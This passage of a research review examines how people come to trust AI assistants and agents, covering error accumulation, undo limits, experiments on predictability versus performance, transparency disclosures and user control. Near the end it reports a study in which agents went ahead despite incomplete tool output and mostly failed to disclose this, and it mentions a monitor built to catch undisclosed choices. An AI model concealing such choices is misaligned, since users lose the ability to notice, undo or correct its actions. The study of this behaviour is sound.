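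Errors also accumulate when an agent takes many steps. With a 5 percent chance of error at each step, about 40 percent of ten-step jobs contain at least one error. An error in the second step may spoil the eight that follow, so undoing the last step isn't enough. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents. Most checked the final result, searched the history from the beginning for the first mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. Even when looking for errors, people missed them in 5 of 40 trials.

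Zhou and colleagues extended Horvitz's reasoning from a single decision to a chain of them. Their method places checks where they minimize the total expected time spent checking, finding errors and redoing work. In an experiment with 48 people and a simulated agent, this reduced the time per task by 13.54 percent compared with checking only at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. Most of the benefit came from early errors, where the method saved about 29 percent. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5 percent slower. Every run in the comparison contained an error, so the method would save less time with a more accurate agent.

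A simple undo also becomes less useful the longer an error goes unnoticed, because people keep working and the undo can erase what they've done since. Suppose the assistant rewrites a paragraph of a shared proposal on Monday, a colleague edits another paragraph on Tuesday, and Dana notices the assistant's mistake on Wednesday. If she restores the version from before the mistake, she deletes her colleague's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files, and restoring the whole file erased the later edits every time. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's change when the later edit was in a separate paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, it stopped and left the conflict for a person to settle.

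An agent with memory can build on its own errors. If the assistant wrongly records that Dana prefers early meetings, deleting that note won't move the twenty meetings it has already booked. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of research on agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every action to the records behind it, so that someone who finds a bad record can trace what it caused. Researchers have studied rollback less than any other stage of memory management the survey examined.

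An undo button can make an action look safer than it is. Claude Code's checkpoints don't cover files that the agent changes through shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or most edits by helper agents. Reopening a closed browser tab doesn't always restore unsaved text either. Waghmare and Sufi found that Chromium and Firefox restored text in a simple form but Safari didn't, and all three lost text in a richer editor. PocketOS had backups, but the command that deleted its data also deleted them.

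Even a small chance that undo will fail can change whether an assistant should ask before acting. Suppose Dana notices 99 percent of errors in time, but undo works only nine times in ten. The value of asking first rises from 0.14 to 0.83 minutes, which is more than the half minute that asking takes. The assistant should therefore keep asking for her approval, but it would have stopped if it had assumed that undo always worked.

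## Experiments that separate predictability from performance

By the earlier calculations, Dana saves time when the assistant's errors follow a pattern, but that does not mean she trusts it more. The effect on trust is hard to test because machines that people find predictable usually also perform well. Some researchers ask people to rate a machine on several qualities and look for the rating that correlates most strongly with trust. Others build machines that make the same number of errors, with errors that follow a pattern in some machines and are random in others, and compare how much people trust each kind.

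### The pasteurizer experiments

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) tested whether trust in a machine develops in the order proposed for couples, from predictability to dependability to faith. Six male engineering students ran a simulated milk pasteurization plant, trying to finish as much milk as possible. Raw milk flowed from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counted as finished, cooler milk returned to the vat, and hotter milk went to waste. The students controlled the heater by hand and could run the pump either by hand or automatically.

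The students rated the pump by marking a line that ran from "not at all" to "extremely high". They rated how well they could predict its behavior from moment to moment (predictability), how far they could count on it to do its job (dependability), how well it would cope with other conditions in the future (faith), and how much they trusted it overall. Muir and Moray then used regression to find which of the first three ratings best accounted for overall trust at different times. At first it was faith, then dependability, and finally predictability.

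A "best predictor" here is only the rating that tracks trust most closely, so the result does not show how making the pump more predictable would have affected early trust.

The same experiments did vary the pump's behavior, though. The pump could deliver the flow the student asked for, miss it by a constant error, or miss it by an error that kept changing. Students trusted the exact pump most and the pump with the changing error least. This fits the idea that people value predictability, since an operator can compensate for a pump that always runs fast by the same amount.

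But trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function also spread to other functions of the same component, though not to separate equipment. If Dana sees the assistant as a single component, a botched calendar invitation could make her doubt its email summaries too, but her doubts may stop at the calendar if she sees the two tools as separate.

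Lee, Yamani and colleagues rebuilt the plant in new software and repeated the procedure for *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021). Jieun Lee's thesis gives the details. Twelve male students in Japan took part, but the analysis covered only nine because three let the vat run empty and crashed the plant. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage. After the students first used the automatic pump, dependability accounted for 90 percent of the variation in their trust, compared with 45 percent for faith and 42 percent for predictability.

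In *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) reported two further experiments, one with engineering students, as in the 1996 study. Dependability was again the best predictor of trust at first, and predictability and faith became important later. The replications therefore supported neither the order Muir proposed nor the one Muir and Moray found.

They are also weak evidence that dependability is what creates early trust. With nine people, if a rating accounts for 42 percent of the variation, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost none to about 85 percent. At two of the four stages, the ratings of predictability and dependability were so closely correlated that the regression could not reliably separate them. When Lee left dependability out of the analysis of the first training session, predictability and faith together explained trust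 about as well as dependability had alone.

The wording of the questions is also a problem. Asking people whether they can count on a pump to do its job is close to asking whether they trust it, so a strong correlation between the two answers is unsurprising and does little to explain why people trust the pump.

Lee suggests that people's habits have changed since the original experiment. The 1996 students used the automatic pump 12 percent of the time, against 64 percent in the first replication and 27 percent among the engineering students in the thesis's later replication. Someone who leaves the pump on automatic has more reason to care whether it works properly. However, the studies also differed in country, training and pay, so changed habits may not be the explanation.

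The first replication varied the errors too. On a 100-point scale, trust averaged 83 when the pump's display was accurate, 79 when it always read 10 percent too high, and 75 when its error was random. Only the gap between the accurate and the random display was statistically significant. Errors in the pump itself had no clear effect on trust.

The pump's constant error was 10 percent of the requested flow, while its random error was typically around 2 percent, so the comparison was not fair. Students finished 91 percent of the milk with the constant error and 95 percent with the random one, so the more predictable pump also performed worse. Several students noticed that something was wrong but could not say how the errors differed, so the regularity of the constant error probably helped them little.

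### Equal hit rates, different kinds of error

*Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) came closer to holding performance fixed. Thirty people, mostly postgraduate students, played a game in which they defended cities from falling missiles. A software agent aimed the gun, and the player decided when to fire. Players could take over the aiming at any time.

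The researchers built two good agents, which hit about 70 percent of the missiles when they played alone in simulations, and two poor ones, which hit about 30 percent. In each pair, one agent was biased and always aimed off in the same direction, such as above and to the right, while the other made random errors. Each player also tried a perfect agent and played without any agent. Players completed three 90-second rounds with each agent, and after each round they rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11.

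| Agent | Trust (1 to 11) | Missiles destroyed with the player | Seconds the player controlled the aim, per round | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, biased | 7.82 | 82% | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| Good, random | 6.28 | 72% | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| Poor, biased | 2.16 | 60% | 24.2 | 14.6 |
| Poor, random | 2.17 | 58% | 27.7 | 15.5 |
| Perfect | 10.61 | 98% | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| None | – | 64% | 25.1 | – |

One passage in the paper swaps the labels of the good and poor agents, but the results tables match the scores above.

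Predictable errors raised trust by about 1.5 points when the agent was good and not at all when it was poor. Better performance raised trust by 4.1 points for the random agents and 5.7 for the biased ones. By these averages, performance mattered much more than predictability. But in the paper's statistical test, predictability had the stronger effect on trust, which is hard to reconcile with the averages.

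The size of the performance effect also depends on how far apart the researchers set the agents. The gap between hitting 70 percent and hitting 30 is much larger than Dana is likely to face when choosing between two commercial assistants. If trust in the biased agents rises in a straight line with their hit rate, the 1.5 points of trust gained from predictability equals the gain from about 11 percentage points of performance. People would then trust a biased agent that hits 59 percent as much as a random one that hits 70. Nobody tested such a pair, but that comparison is needed to tell whether people prefer a steady system to a slightly better but erratic one.

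The poor agents probably gained nothing from predictability because players had largely stopped using them, and knowing which way an agent misses is useful only if you still let it aim. With the poor biased agent, players controlled the aim for 24 seconds a round, almost as long as when they played alone, and they destroyed slightly fewer missiles. Trust ratings for both poor agents were also close to the bottom of the scale, leaving little room for a difference. The biased one did seem slightly less tiring to work with.

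Even among the good agents, the experiment did not fully separate predictability from performance. On their own, the biased and random agents hit the same number of missiles, but with a player's help the biased agent destroyed 82 percent and the random one 72 percent. A player who sees that the biased agent always aims too high can correct its aim, so the pair does better. Players may have trusted the biased agent because they could foresee its errors or because they were winning more.

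Dana would have the same difficulty explaining her own trust. If she checks every invitation to Singapore and corrects the hour, few errors reach her clients and the assistant seems to work well. To find out what causes the trust, researchers would need to let people see the errors but not correct them.

A system that rarely fails gives its users few chances to learn how it fails. *"Good Enough" Agents* (Rodriguez, 2023) reports an experiment with 119 people and simulated robots in which lower performance could help people calibrate their trust, because they had several errors to learn from. Dana could therefore take longer to learn to predict a more accurate assistant.

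### Experiments with generative AI

Few experiments with language models seem to have varied consistency while holding accuracy fixed. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) is one of the closest. In this small study, 19 people at a university saw either one or ten answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to the same question. When asked which of three characters in a logic puzzle had an elder brother, for example, GPT-4 sometimes named Keira, sometimes Clarissa, and sometimes nobody.

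Seeing ten answers made no statistically significant difference to trust, but the study had too few participants to reliably detect anything but a large effect. In interviews, some participants took agreement between the answers as a sign of reliability. One also thought that varied answers showed how much the model knew, and a user who thinks this way would not trust the model less for being inconsistent.

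The study varied how much of the model's inconsistency people could see, but not the model itself. A proper test would compare two equally accurate assistants, one that gives the same answer whenever a user repeats a question and one that gives varying answers. Researchers can already measure how consistent answers seem to users. For *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025), 2,976 people rated the similarity of answers to 100 prompts. Research on trust is less advanced. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 people's experiences with false answers, notes a lack of work on how such answers affect trust.

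A larger experiment varied which tasks an AI tool got wrong. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by a tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, the tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The bidding procedure gave them a reason to bid what they thought using the tool was worth.

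The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more, because a tool that fails at simple things but manages hard ones would seem less predictable. Bids averaged 23 cents when the tool failed on easy diagrams and 25 cents when it failed on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bids fell more clearly with the number of errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

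This is weaker evidence against predictability than it looks, because both groups saw errors that followed a simple rule, and the experimenters ordered the tasks by difficulty to make the rule easy to spot. People may not mind a strange pattern of errors as long as they can see it. Anthis and colleagues make a similar distinction between how well a tool's abilities match a user's expectations and how clearly the user perceives those abilities. A calculator's abilities are very different from a person's, but people know what it can do and use it without hesitation. Comparing a clear pattern with random errors would test predictability more directly, and the experimenters suggest varying how easy the pattern is to learn.

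Participants also reacted less to performance than a simple calculation would suggest. Someone who cared only about average winnings, and expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids dropped by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they had good reason to expect less success than in the demonstration, but that does not obviously explain why the error rate affected bids so little.

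### When an error comes and how serious it is

If Dana judged the assistant only by its error rate, it wouldn't matter whether a mistake came on the first job or the last. Freel, Pias and colleagues tested this with 364 people in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025). Participants played either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media, and watched an AI classify 14 images. In most groups, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image at the beginning, at the end or somewhere in between. The mistake was either mild or severe, as judged by people in an earlier study. Everyone who saw a mistake therefore saw the same performance, 13 right out of 14.

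A severe mistake at the end reduced trust the most, to an average of 2.72 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.35 when the final mistake was mild. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The differences were clear only in the military role. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no errors, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer statistically significant.

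Participants rated their trust only after the last image, so those who saw a late mistake had no chance to see the classifier recover. Suppose Dana keeps a running score that starts at 100 and moves a fifth of the way toward each new result, with 100 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the assistant makes one mistake in 14 jobs, the score ends at 99 if the mistake was on the first job and 80 if it was on the last. Giving recent results more weight is reasonable if the assistant may have changed, for instance after an update.

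Other experiments suggest that early errors do more lasting harm. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), people with experience in the subject used a system that either started well and got worse or started badly and improved. When the system got worse, 21 of 28 people said their trust fell over time, but when it improved, only 8 of 27 reported even a slight rise. If trust had simply followed the system's performance, it should have risen in one group about as much as it fell in the other.

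One reason may be that people react more to failures than to successes, as *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found with 75 people who used an automated aid in 40 trials of a memory task. A researcher's undated university blog post, *most people dont trust automation*, describes a more extreme case. A machine's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 percent over 300 trials, but trust kept falling even after the machine stopped making mistakes. According to the post, automation that is less than about 70 percent accurate tends to lose trust continually, so these users may have given up on the machine before it became useful.

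There is also evidence that trust can recover. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people rated a robot that helped with bathing. Their trust fell when it first made errors, then returned almost to its original level even though the errors continued. The researchers could not tell why, but suggested that people may have found the errors mild. Lee describes a study of automated driving in which trust dipped just after the car asked the driver to take over, then kept rising as the car drove without faults. Some of Freel and colleagues' participants also changed their minds. One wrote that the classifier, which had made a mistake on the first image, "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool."

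People seem to forgive a mild, isolated error followed by successes, but may not forgive a long run of poor performance at the start. In experiments with a fixed series of trials, though, participants see the later successes whether or not they still trust the machine. Outside the experiment, someone can stop using an assistant for scheduling after one bad invitation, so these experiments probably underestimate how long an early error can keep people away.

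### Algorithm aversion since 2015

In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues named this tendency to abandon a tool after seeing it fail "algorithm aversion". According to a summary by Anthis and colleagues, people stop using fairly simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and penalize them more harshly than human advisers. If this were true of AI assistants in general, one visible error on the first morning could matter more than a good overall record.

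Later research does not support such a general rule. Other experiments found algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's, and automation bias, in which they favor automated advice even when it is wrong. The results depend on whether people see the task as objective or subjective, and on whether the researchers describe the algorithm as a novice or an expert. Later experiments on user control show that letting people override the algorithm's output also matters. In an experiment that Freel and colleagues cite, people kept relying on an automated engine monitor even after a simulated catastrophic failure.

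In the more recent diagram experiment, people who had seen the tool fail on half its tasks still bid an average of 21 cents to use it, so they had hardly given up on it. But they could not choose a human adviser instead, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have forgiven a person more readily. Most of the older work used tools that gave a single forecast or a multiple-choice answer. Users can do little with a wrong forecast except accept or reject it, but they can fix a chatbot's poor draft or reword the request, and they may wonder whether their original request caused the problem.

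### Short sessions, low stakes and single ratings

Players in Daronnat and colleagues' study spent four and a half minutes with each agent, and Freel and colleagues' whole study took participants about 14 minutes. Renata and Lee note in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* that studies of individuals' and teams' trust in automation typically last only hours or days. We can learn from such sessions how Dana might react on the first morning, but little about how Dana might react in the third week.

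They also make patterns unusually easy to learn. In the missile game, more than 150 missiles fell during the three rounds with each agent, and a biased agent's aim was off in the same direction every time. Dana's assistant may send only 20 invitations to other time zones in a month, among hundreds of other jobs. She might need weeks to notice a pattern that a player saw in the first minute, so predictability can probably affect trust sooner in the game than in work like hers.

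A single trust rating doesn't show why someone gave it. Someone who gives an agent 8 out of 11 may mean that it aims well or that its misses are easy to correct, and this difference is crucial for separating predictability from performance. The ratings in the missile game did at least correlate with behavior, since players who trusted an agent more took control from it less. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), recent reviews found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance when people use a system repeatedly.

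Low stakes make these experiments less realistic. They also make it doubtful that the experiments measure trust as Lee and See define it, because that definition requires that the person could suffer harm. The missile players received a £10 voucher for taking part, and the military classifier was imaginary, so its mistakes harmed no one. Bids for the diagram tool used real money but were limited to 50 cents each.

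Higher stakes could make people care more about performance, because each error does more harm, or more about predictability, because knowing where to check is more useful. Lee cites 2018 research by Balfe and colleagues, which found that predictability was one of the important factors in professional rail operators' trust in automation on a real railway. Lee suggests that these operators differed from the students at the simulated milk plant because the operators could not risk ignoring even minor errors.

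## Experiments on what to show the user

The players in the missile game learned an agent's faults by watching it miss. An assistant can spare its user some of that by showing more than the finished job, which researchers call transparency. Four kinds of disclosure could help Dana predict what the assistant will do:

- Its reasons. If she knows how the assistant picks a meeting time, she may foresee when that method will fail.
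- Its strengths and weaknesses. A poor record with time zones tells her in advance which invitations to check.
- Its uncertainty about the job at hand. If the assistant marks the hours it is unsure of, she can check those without knowing any pattern.
- The choices it made without being told. If she sees that it booked an hour because she gave no length, she knows what it will assume next time.

Any of these could also raise Dana's trust without calibrating it. Suppose the assistant gets 80 of 100 jobs right and she accepts 80 percent of its work, good or bad. She then accepts 64 right results and 16 wrong ones. If a disclosure leads her to accept 90 percent of everything, she accepts 72 right results and 18 wrong ones. If it instead leads her to accept 90 percent of the right results and only 40 percent of the wrong ones, she accepts 72 right results and 8 wrong ones. She might report the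 same rise in trust in both cases, but the first involves more overreliance, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines as accepting an AI's incorrect output or handing it a decision inappropriately.

### Reasons

Many AI products now show a version of the reasoning that a model produces before it answers. This should help a user who knows something the model doesn't. If the assistant explains that it chose 9 a.m. because the client's calendar is empty, and Dana knows that his flight lands at 8:30, she can overrule it.

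Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people use their own knowledge in this way. They pre-registered the experiment, recording their plan before collecting data. Acting as hiring managers, 752 people judged 40 résumés, each first alone and then again after seeing a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model. For the first 20 résumés, both the person and the AI had ratings of the candidate's education and experience. For the other 20, the person also had a rating of personality fit, which counted for more than either of the other ratings. Participants were told that the AI could not see the personality rating.

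One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw one line of reasoning leading to it, and a third saw three lines of reasoning. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would do worse than people who had the personality rating but better than people who didn't. People therefore had good reason to agree with the AI less in the second half.

| Shown with the recommendation | Agreement when both had the same information | Agreement when the person knew more | Accuracy gained from the extra rating |
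|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2% |
| Brief reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2% |
| Extensive reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0% |

Everyone agreed with the AI less once they had information it lacked, but those who saw its reasoning reduced their agreement less and gained less accuracy from that information. Shortening the reasoning made no clear difference. Part of the gap in the last column may have a harmless cause, because reasoning also made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 résumés, leaving less room to improve. That cannot explain why reasoning raised agreement most, by about four percentage points, when the AI was missing the most important fact.

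The reasoning may have been persuasive because it included no arguments against the answer. Even in the long version, all three lines of reasoning led to the same recommendation. An argument based on education and experience also looks complete to a reader, since nothing in it indicates that a rating is missing. Similarly, the assistant's reasons for choosing 9 a.m. would be sound but would leave out the flight.

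Chen and colleagues measured agreement, so their results concern reliance more directly than trust as an attitude. Participants also never learned which of their decisions were correct, whereas Dana would hear from the client.

Showing sources seems to help users more than showing explanations. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarizes experiments by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject the wrong ones. A source lets the user check the answer against something outside the model, but only if she opens it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they support the answer poorly. Kim and colleagues also found that both explanations and sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, which might have revealed what the model didn't know.

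### Strengths, weaknesses and uncertainty

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared several ways of telling people how good an AI is. They asked 272 people to judge from personal details whether 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, and told them after each answer whether they were right. One group worked alone. The other four had help from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time:

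- One group saw only its predictions.
- One also learned its overall accuracy.
- One also saw its confidence in each prediction.
- One also saw how often it was right about similar people. This figure came from a second model, trained to find where the first one made mistakes.

People working alone scored 78.0 percent. Those who saw only the predictions scored 79.0, and those who also knew the overall accuracy scored 79.6. Showing confidence raised the average to 82.5, and showing the record for similar people raised it to 81.5. Both averages amount to about 33 correct answers, compared with 31 for people working alone. Only these two groups did significantly better than people working alone.

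The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people. The researchers chose these eight cases so that the figures on screen were a fair warning in four and falsely reassuring in four. The table shows the factor by which each disclosure changed the odds that participants followed the AI, compared with seeing its prediction alone.

| Added to the prediction | AI right | AI wrong, with a warning | AI wrong, with false reassurance |
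|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Knowing the AI's overall accuracy raised reliance by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong, although the two increases for wrong predictions were not statistically significant. The more specific figures calibrated reliance when they were informative, but when they were misleading, people followed more of the AI's wrong predictions than they would have with no figure.

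In practice, the record for similar people worked much like a confidence score, although it sounds like information about strengths and weaknesses. Participants saw a percentage next to each case, not a rule they could remember, such as "often wrong about the self-employed." Behzad and colleagues had considered showing the second model's whole set of rules but decided that it would overwhelm people. A participant could therefore do well by following the number without learning to predict the AI, and the groups did not differ in how well they felt they understood the AI.

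A warning's usefulness depends on how many errors it misses. In the earlier example, Dana's assistant made ten errors in 100 tasks, each check took one minute, and each error she missed lost her 20 minutes. Suppose the assistant flags 20 tasks as uncertain, and these include five of the ten errors. If she checks only those tasks, she spends 20 minutes checking and loses 100 minutes to the five unflagged errors, for a total of 120 minutes. Checking all 100 tasks would take 100 minutes. The 20 flags save her time only if they include at least seven of the ten errors.

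A model can also express uncertainty in words. *Is That Clear?* reports that people rely less on a model's answers when it does so in the first person. This improves calibration only if the model expresses doubt mainly when its answers are wrong. Tests of models' stated confidence, covered later, show how closely their doubts match their errors.

Warnings given before the work starts have worked less well. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in Britain judged 15 predictions by an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Beforehand, some saw examples of confident or uncertain predictions. One group also saw that rotating or blurring a photograph slightly could change the prediction a lot. Only this last group judged individual predictions consistently differently from the group given the least information, and only on about half the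 measures of calibration.

One possible reason is that the warning, like a general notice that an assistant makes mistakes, did not single out any predictions to doubt.

Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, but participants never saw the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they learned beforehand. The set of cases a person saw accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in calibration, compared with 3 percent for the instructions. Much of the set's effect may come from how the researchers measured calibration, which was the gap between a person's ratings and the AI's accuracy on that set. The AI was more accurate on some sets than on others, so the gaps would have differed between sets even if everyone had given the same rating throughout. The set accounted for only 6 percent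 of the variation in the ratings themselves.

### Honesty, process and bias

Mayer and colleagues thought that integrity would matter early in a working relationship. *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024) compared three types of explanation from an AI assistant, each worded to express integrity. The 160 participants estimated the calories in dishes from around the world, using photographs. In each of 15 rounds, the participant guessed, saw the assistant's guess and its explanation, indicated whether the assistant was the better judge, chose which guess to submit, and then saw the right answer. The assistant was right in 11 rounds.

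One group received explanations that stressed honesty, in which the assistant said it cared about being honest and described its uncertainty. A second group's explanations stressed what the researchers called transparency, describing how the assistant had identified the ingredients and reached its answer. A third group's explanations stressed fairness and pointed out possible bias in the data or the algorithm. A fourth group served as the baseline.

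The researchers called trust appropriate when a participant both believed in the better guesser and chose that guess. This happened in 55 percent of rounds with explanations about bias, 43 percent with explanations about honesty, 41 percent with explanations about process and 42 percent at baseline.

The benefit looks smaller if one counts only how often people chose the better guess, whatever they had said about the guessers. In many rounds, people chose the better guess after indicating that the other guesser was better. With those rounds included, people chose the better guess 77 percent of the time with the explanations about bias, 75 percent at baseline, 72 percent with honesty and 71 percent with process. Openness about bias brought people's choices into line with their stated beliefs more than it improved the choices.

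Admitting bias also worked by making people trust the assistant more. One participant reasoned that an assistant that admits its data is biased must be more trustworthy. The share of rounds in which people trusted the assistant too little fell from 12 to 9 percent, and the share in which they trusted it too much rose from 5 to 9 percent, though neither change was statistically significant. Since the assistant was usually right, trusting it more usually helped. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with a poor assistant to find out whether admitting bias helps people judge an AI or simply makes them like it better.

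The explanations about honesty come closest to simply raising trust. On a 100-point meter, they raised trust about 8 points above the baseline after a wrong answer and 3 points above it after a right one, but they barely changed how often trust was appropriate. One participant trusted the assistant partly because it "mostly talks about being honest," which even a bad product can be made to do.

Trust that survives a surprise can be justified, though. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) studied people working with a robot that did something unexpected. People's trust fell when the robot showed little about what it was doing and held steady when it showed more. The outcome affected trust equally in both conditions, so the extra information does not seem to have made people ignore results.

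### Choices made without asking

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children and six adults. The teacher checks the answer against the aquarium's website, sees that the price fits the budget, and has the agent buy the tickets. At the door, the class owes a surcharge because the agent had assumed all the children lived in the state. The price was correct for the question as asked, and the teacher would have had to know that residency mattered to catch the error.

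To test whether seeing alternatives helps, the researchers showed 48 people with some training in statistics the results of AI data analysis. One question was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Analysts can reasonably answer it in several ways, depending on the variables and statistical model they choose. For one question, each participant saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result out of nine. For another, they saw three or all nine side by side. They stated their beliefs before and after seeing the results.

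The main measure was how far people moved toward the extreme result, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. Someone who first guesses 2, sees a result of 10 and settles on 6 scores 0.5. Seeing several analyses lowered the score by 0.28, a large effect. People who saw several also took an average of 138 seconds longer and found the material 0.67 points harder on a nine-point scale. Showing nine analyses instead of three seemed to add little. Two-thirds of participants preferred seeing several.

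People rarely thought of alternatives unprompted. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis. Showing users a record of what the agent did and leaving them to question it therefore seems unlikely to expose many hidden choices.

The single analysis was extreme by design, so the experiment shows what happens when an agent's choice is unrepresentative. An agent that happened to pick a typical analysis would mislead people less. Experts had also worked out the alternatives in advance, whereas an agent in real use would have to find them itself. Spending an extra 138 seconds may be sensible for a budget forecast, but doing so for each of twenty calendar invitations a day would take Dana 46 minutes.

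In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) from the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind showed people an agent's choices while it was still working. They first interviewed 12 daily users of agents. Ten often watched the agent for errors, but most found its running commentary hard to follow. One couldn't judge what the agent was doing and had almost no way to predict it, but still said, "I basically trust it."

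The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's window that lists decisions the user's request left open. For someone building a tool to plan a potluck dinner, it might show the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. Sixteen employees of a large technology company made short videos or small web programs, with and without the panel. Six of them caught unwanted decisions before the agent had finished. One realized partway through that the agent was building the wrong kind of game, and stepped in. Without the panel, the same person didn't understand what the agent was doing until they saw the result.

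Participants felt more involved with Sidecar, rating their involvement 5 out of 7 instead of 3.5, but mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5. They also spent 13 percent of their waiting time in other browser tabs, down from 35 percent. The extra attention is good for oversight, but Dana uses the assistant to free up time for other things. The panel also has to show choices that are relevant to the user. One designer had no use for decisions about an algorithm and wanted to know where the agent had got its fonts and spacing. The study shows that people can catch unwanted choices this way, but not how much better their decisions become. Pu and colleagues did not measure overreliance, and five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest.

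An assistant can also decide not to act, and users may not realize it. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), 16 people used an assistant that decided when to speak. Some thought its silence was a delay until they saw a log of when it had decided not to speak. Participants rated the log 6.4 out of 7 for helping them understand those decisions, and some then disagreed with the decisions. A similar log could show Dana that the assistant has been leaving certain emails unanswered on purpose.

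In *Atlas* (2026), researchers who used agents in their work said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions served their question. One followed the agent's top recommendation 80 percent of the time when it laid out the options with reasons. Given the hiring experiment, a high rate of agreement with a well-argued list is not enough to show that the recommendations were good, though they may have been.

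Agents do not reliably report their own choices. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on tasks where a tool gave them incomplete output. When the user could undo the action, 12 agents went ahead despite the incomplete output, and 11 of them disclosed this in at most half of those runs, so the user might not know that there was anything to undo. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests a possible remedy, a separate monitor that looks for important choices the agent never showed the user.

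### Whether a preview would be enough

Dana might need few of these disclosures if she could see each action before it happened. A preview of the Singapore invitation showing the hour in both cities would let her spot the mistake without knowing the assistant's reasons, confidence or record with time zones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, gives this view some support. Practitioners cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. But they did not want constant interruptions, which a preview of every action would bring.

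The aquarium teacher, however, saw something close to a preview and approved the purchase. The total looked right because the screen didn't show the assumption behind it. A preview can replace an explanation only if it includes the choices the user didn't make, such as "priced for state residents." A preview also comes too late to help Dana decide which jobs to give the assistant, because for that she needs to know what it does badly.

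## Experiments on user control and irreversible actions

A preview protects Dana only if the assistant waits for her answer before acting. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied how people react to an agent that doesn't wait. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can execute commands, edit files and send messages. All of them had used ChatGPT, but few had much experience with agents and none had used OpenClaw.

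In sessions of about 45 minutes, each student gave the agent the same five jobs in the same order:

- Find a tuition deadline in a folder of mixed documents.
- Write and send an email asking a professor for clarification.
- Compare three internship offers and recommend one.
- Plan two days around assignments, a club meeting, a work shift and exam preparation.
- Identify the final version of an assignment and check that nothing is missing before submission.

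The documents were invented, and the email went out from a test account. After each job, the students gave seven ratings from 1 to 5. The table shows the averages. "Predictability" is how well students understood, before the agent acted, what it would do. The paper calls this "transparency".

| Job | Success | Trust | Supervision needed | Usefulness | Predictability | Wish for approval | Need to verify |
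|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.05 | 4.30 | 4.00 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Send email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.45 | 3.20 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.10 | 4.35 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 3.75 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.35 | 4.25 | 3.70 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

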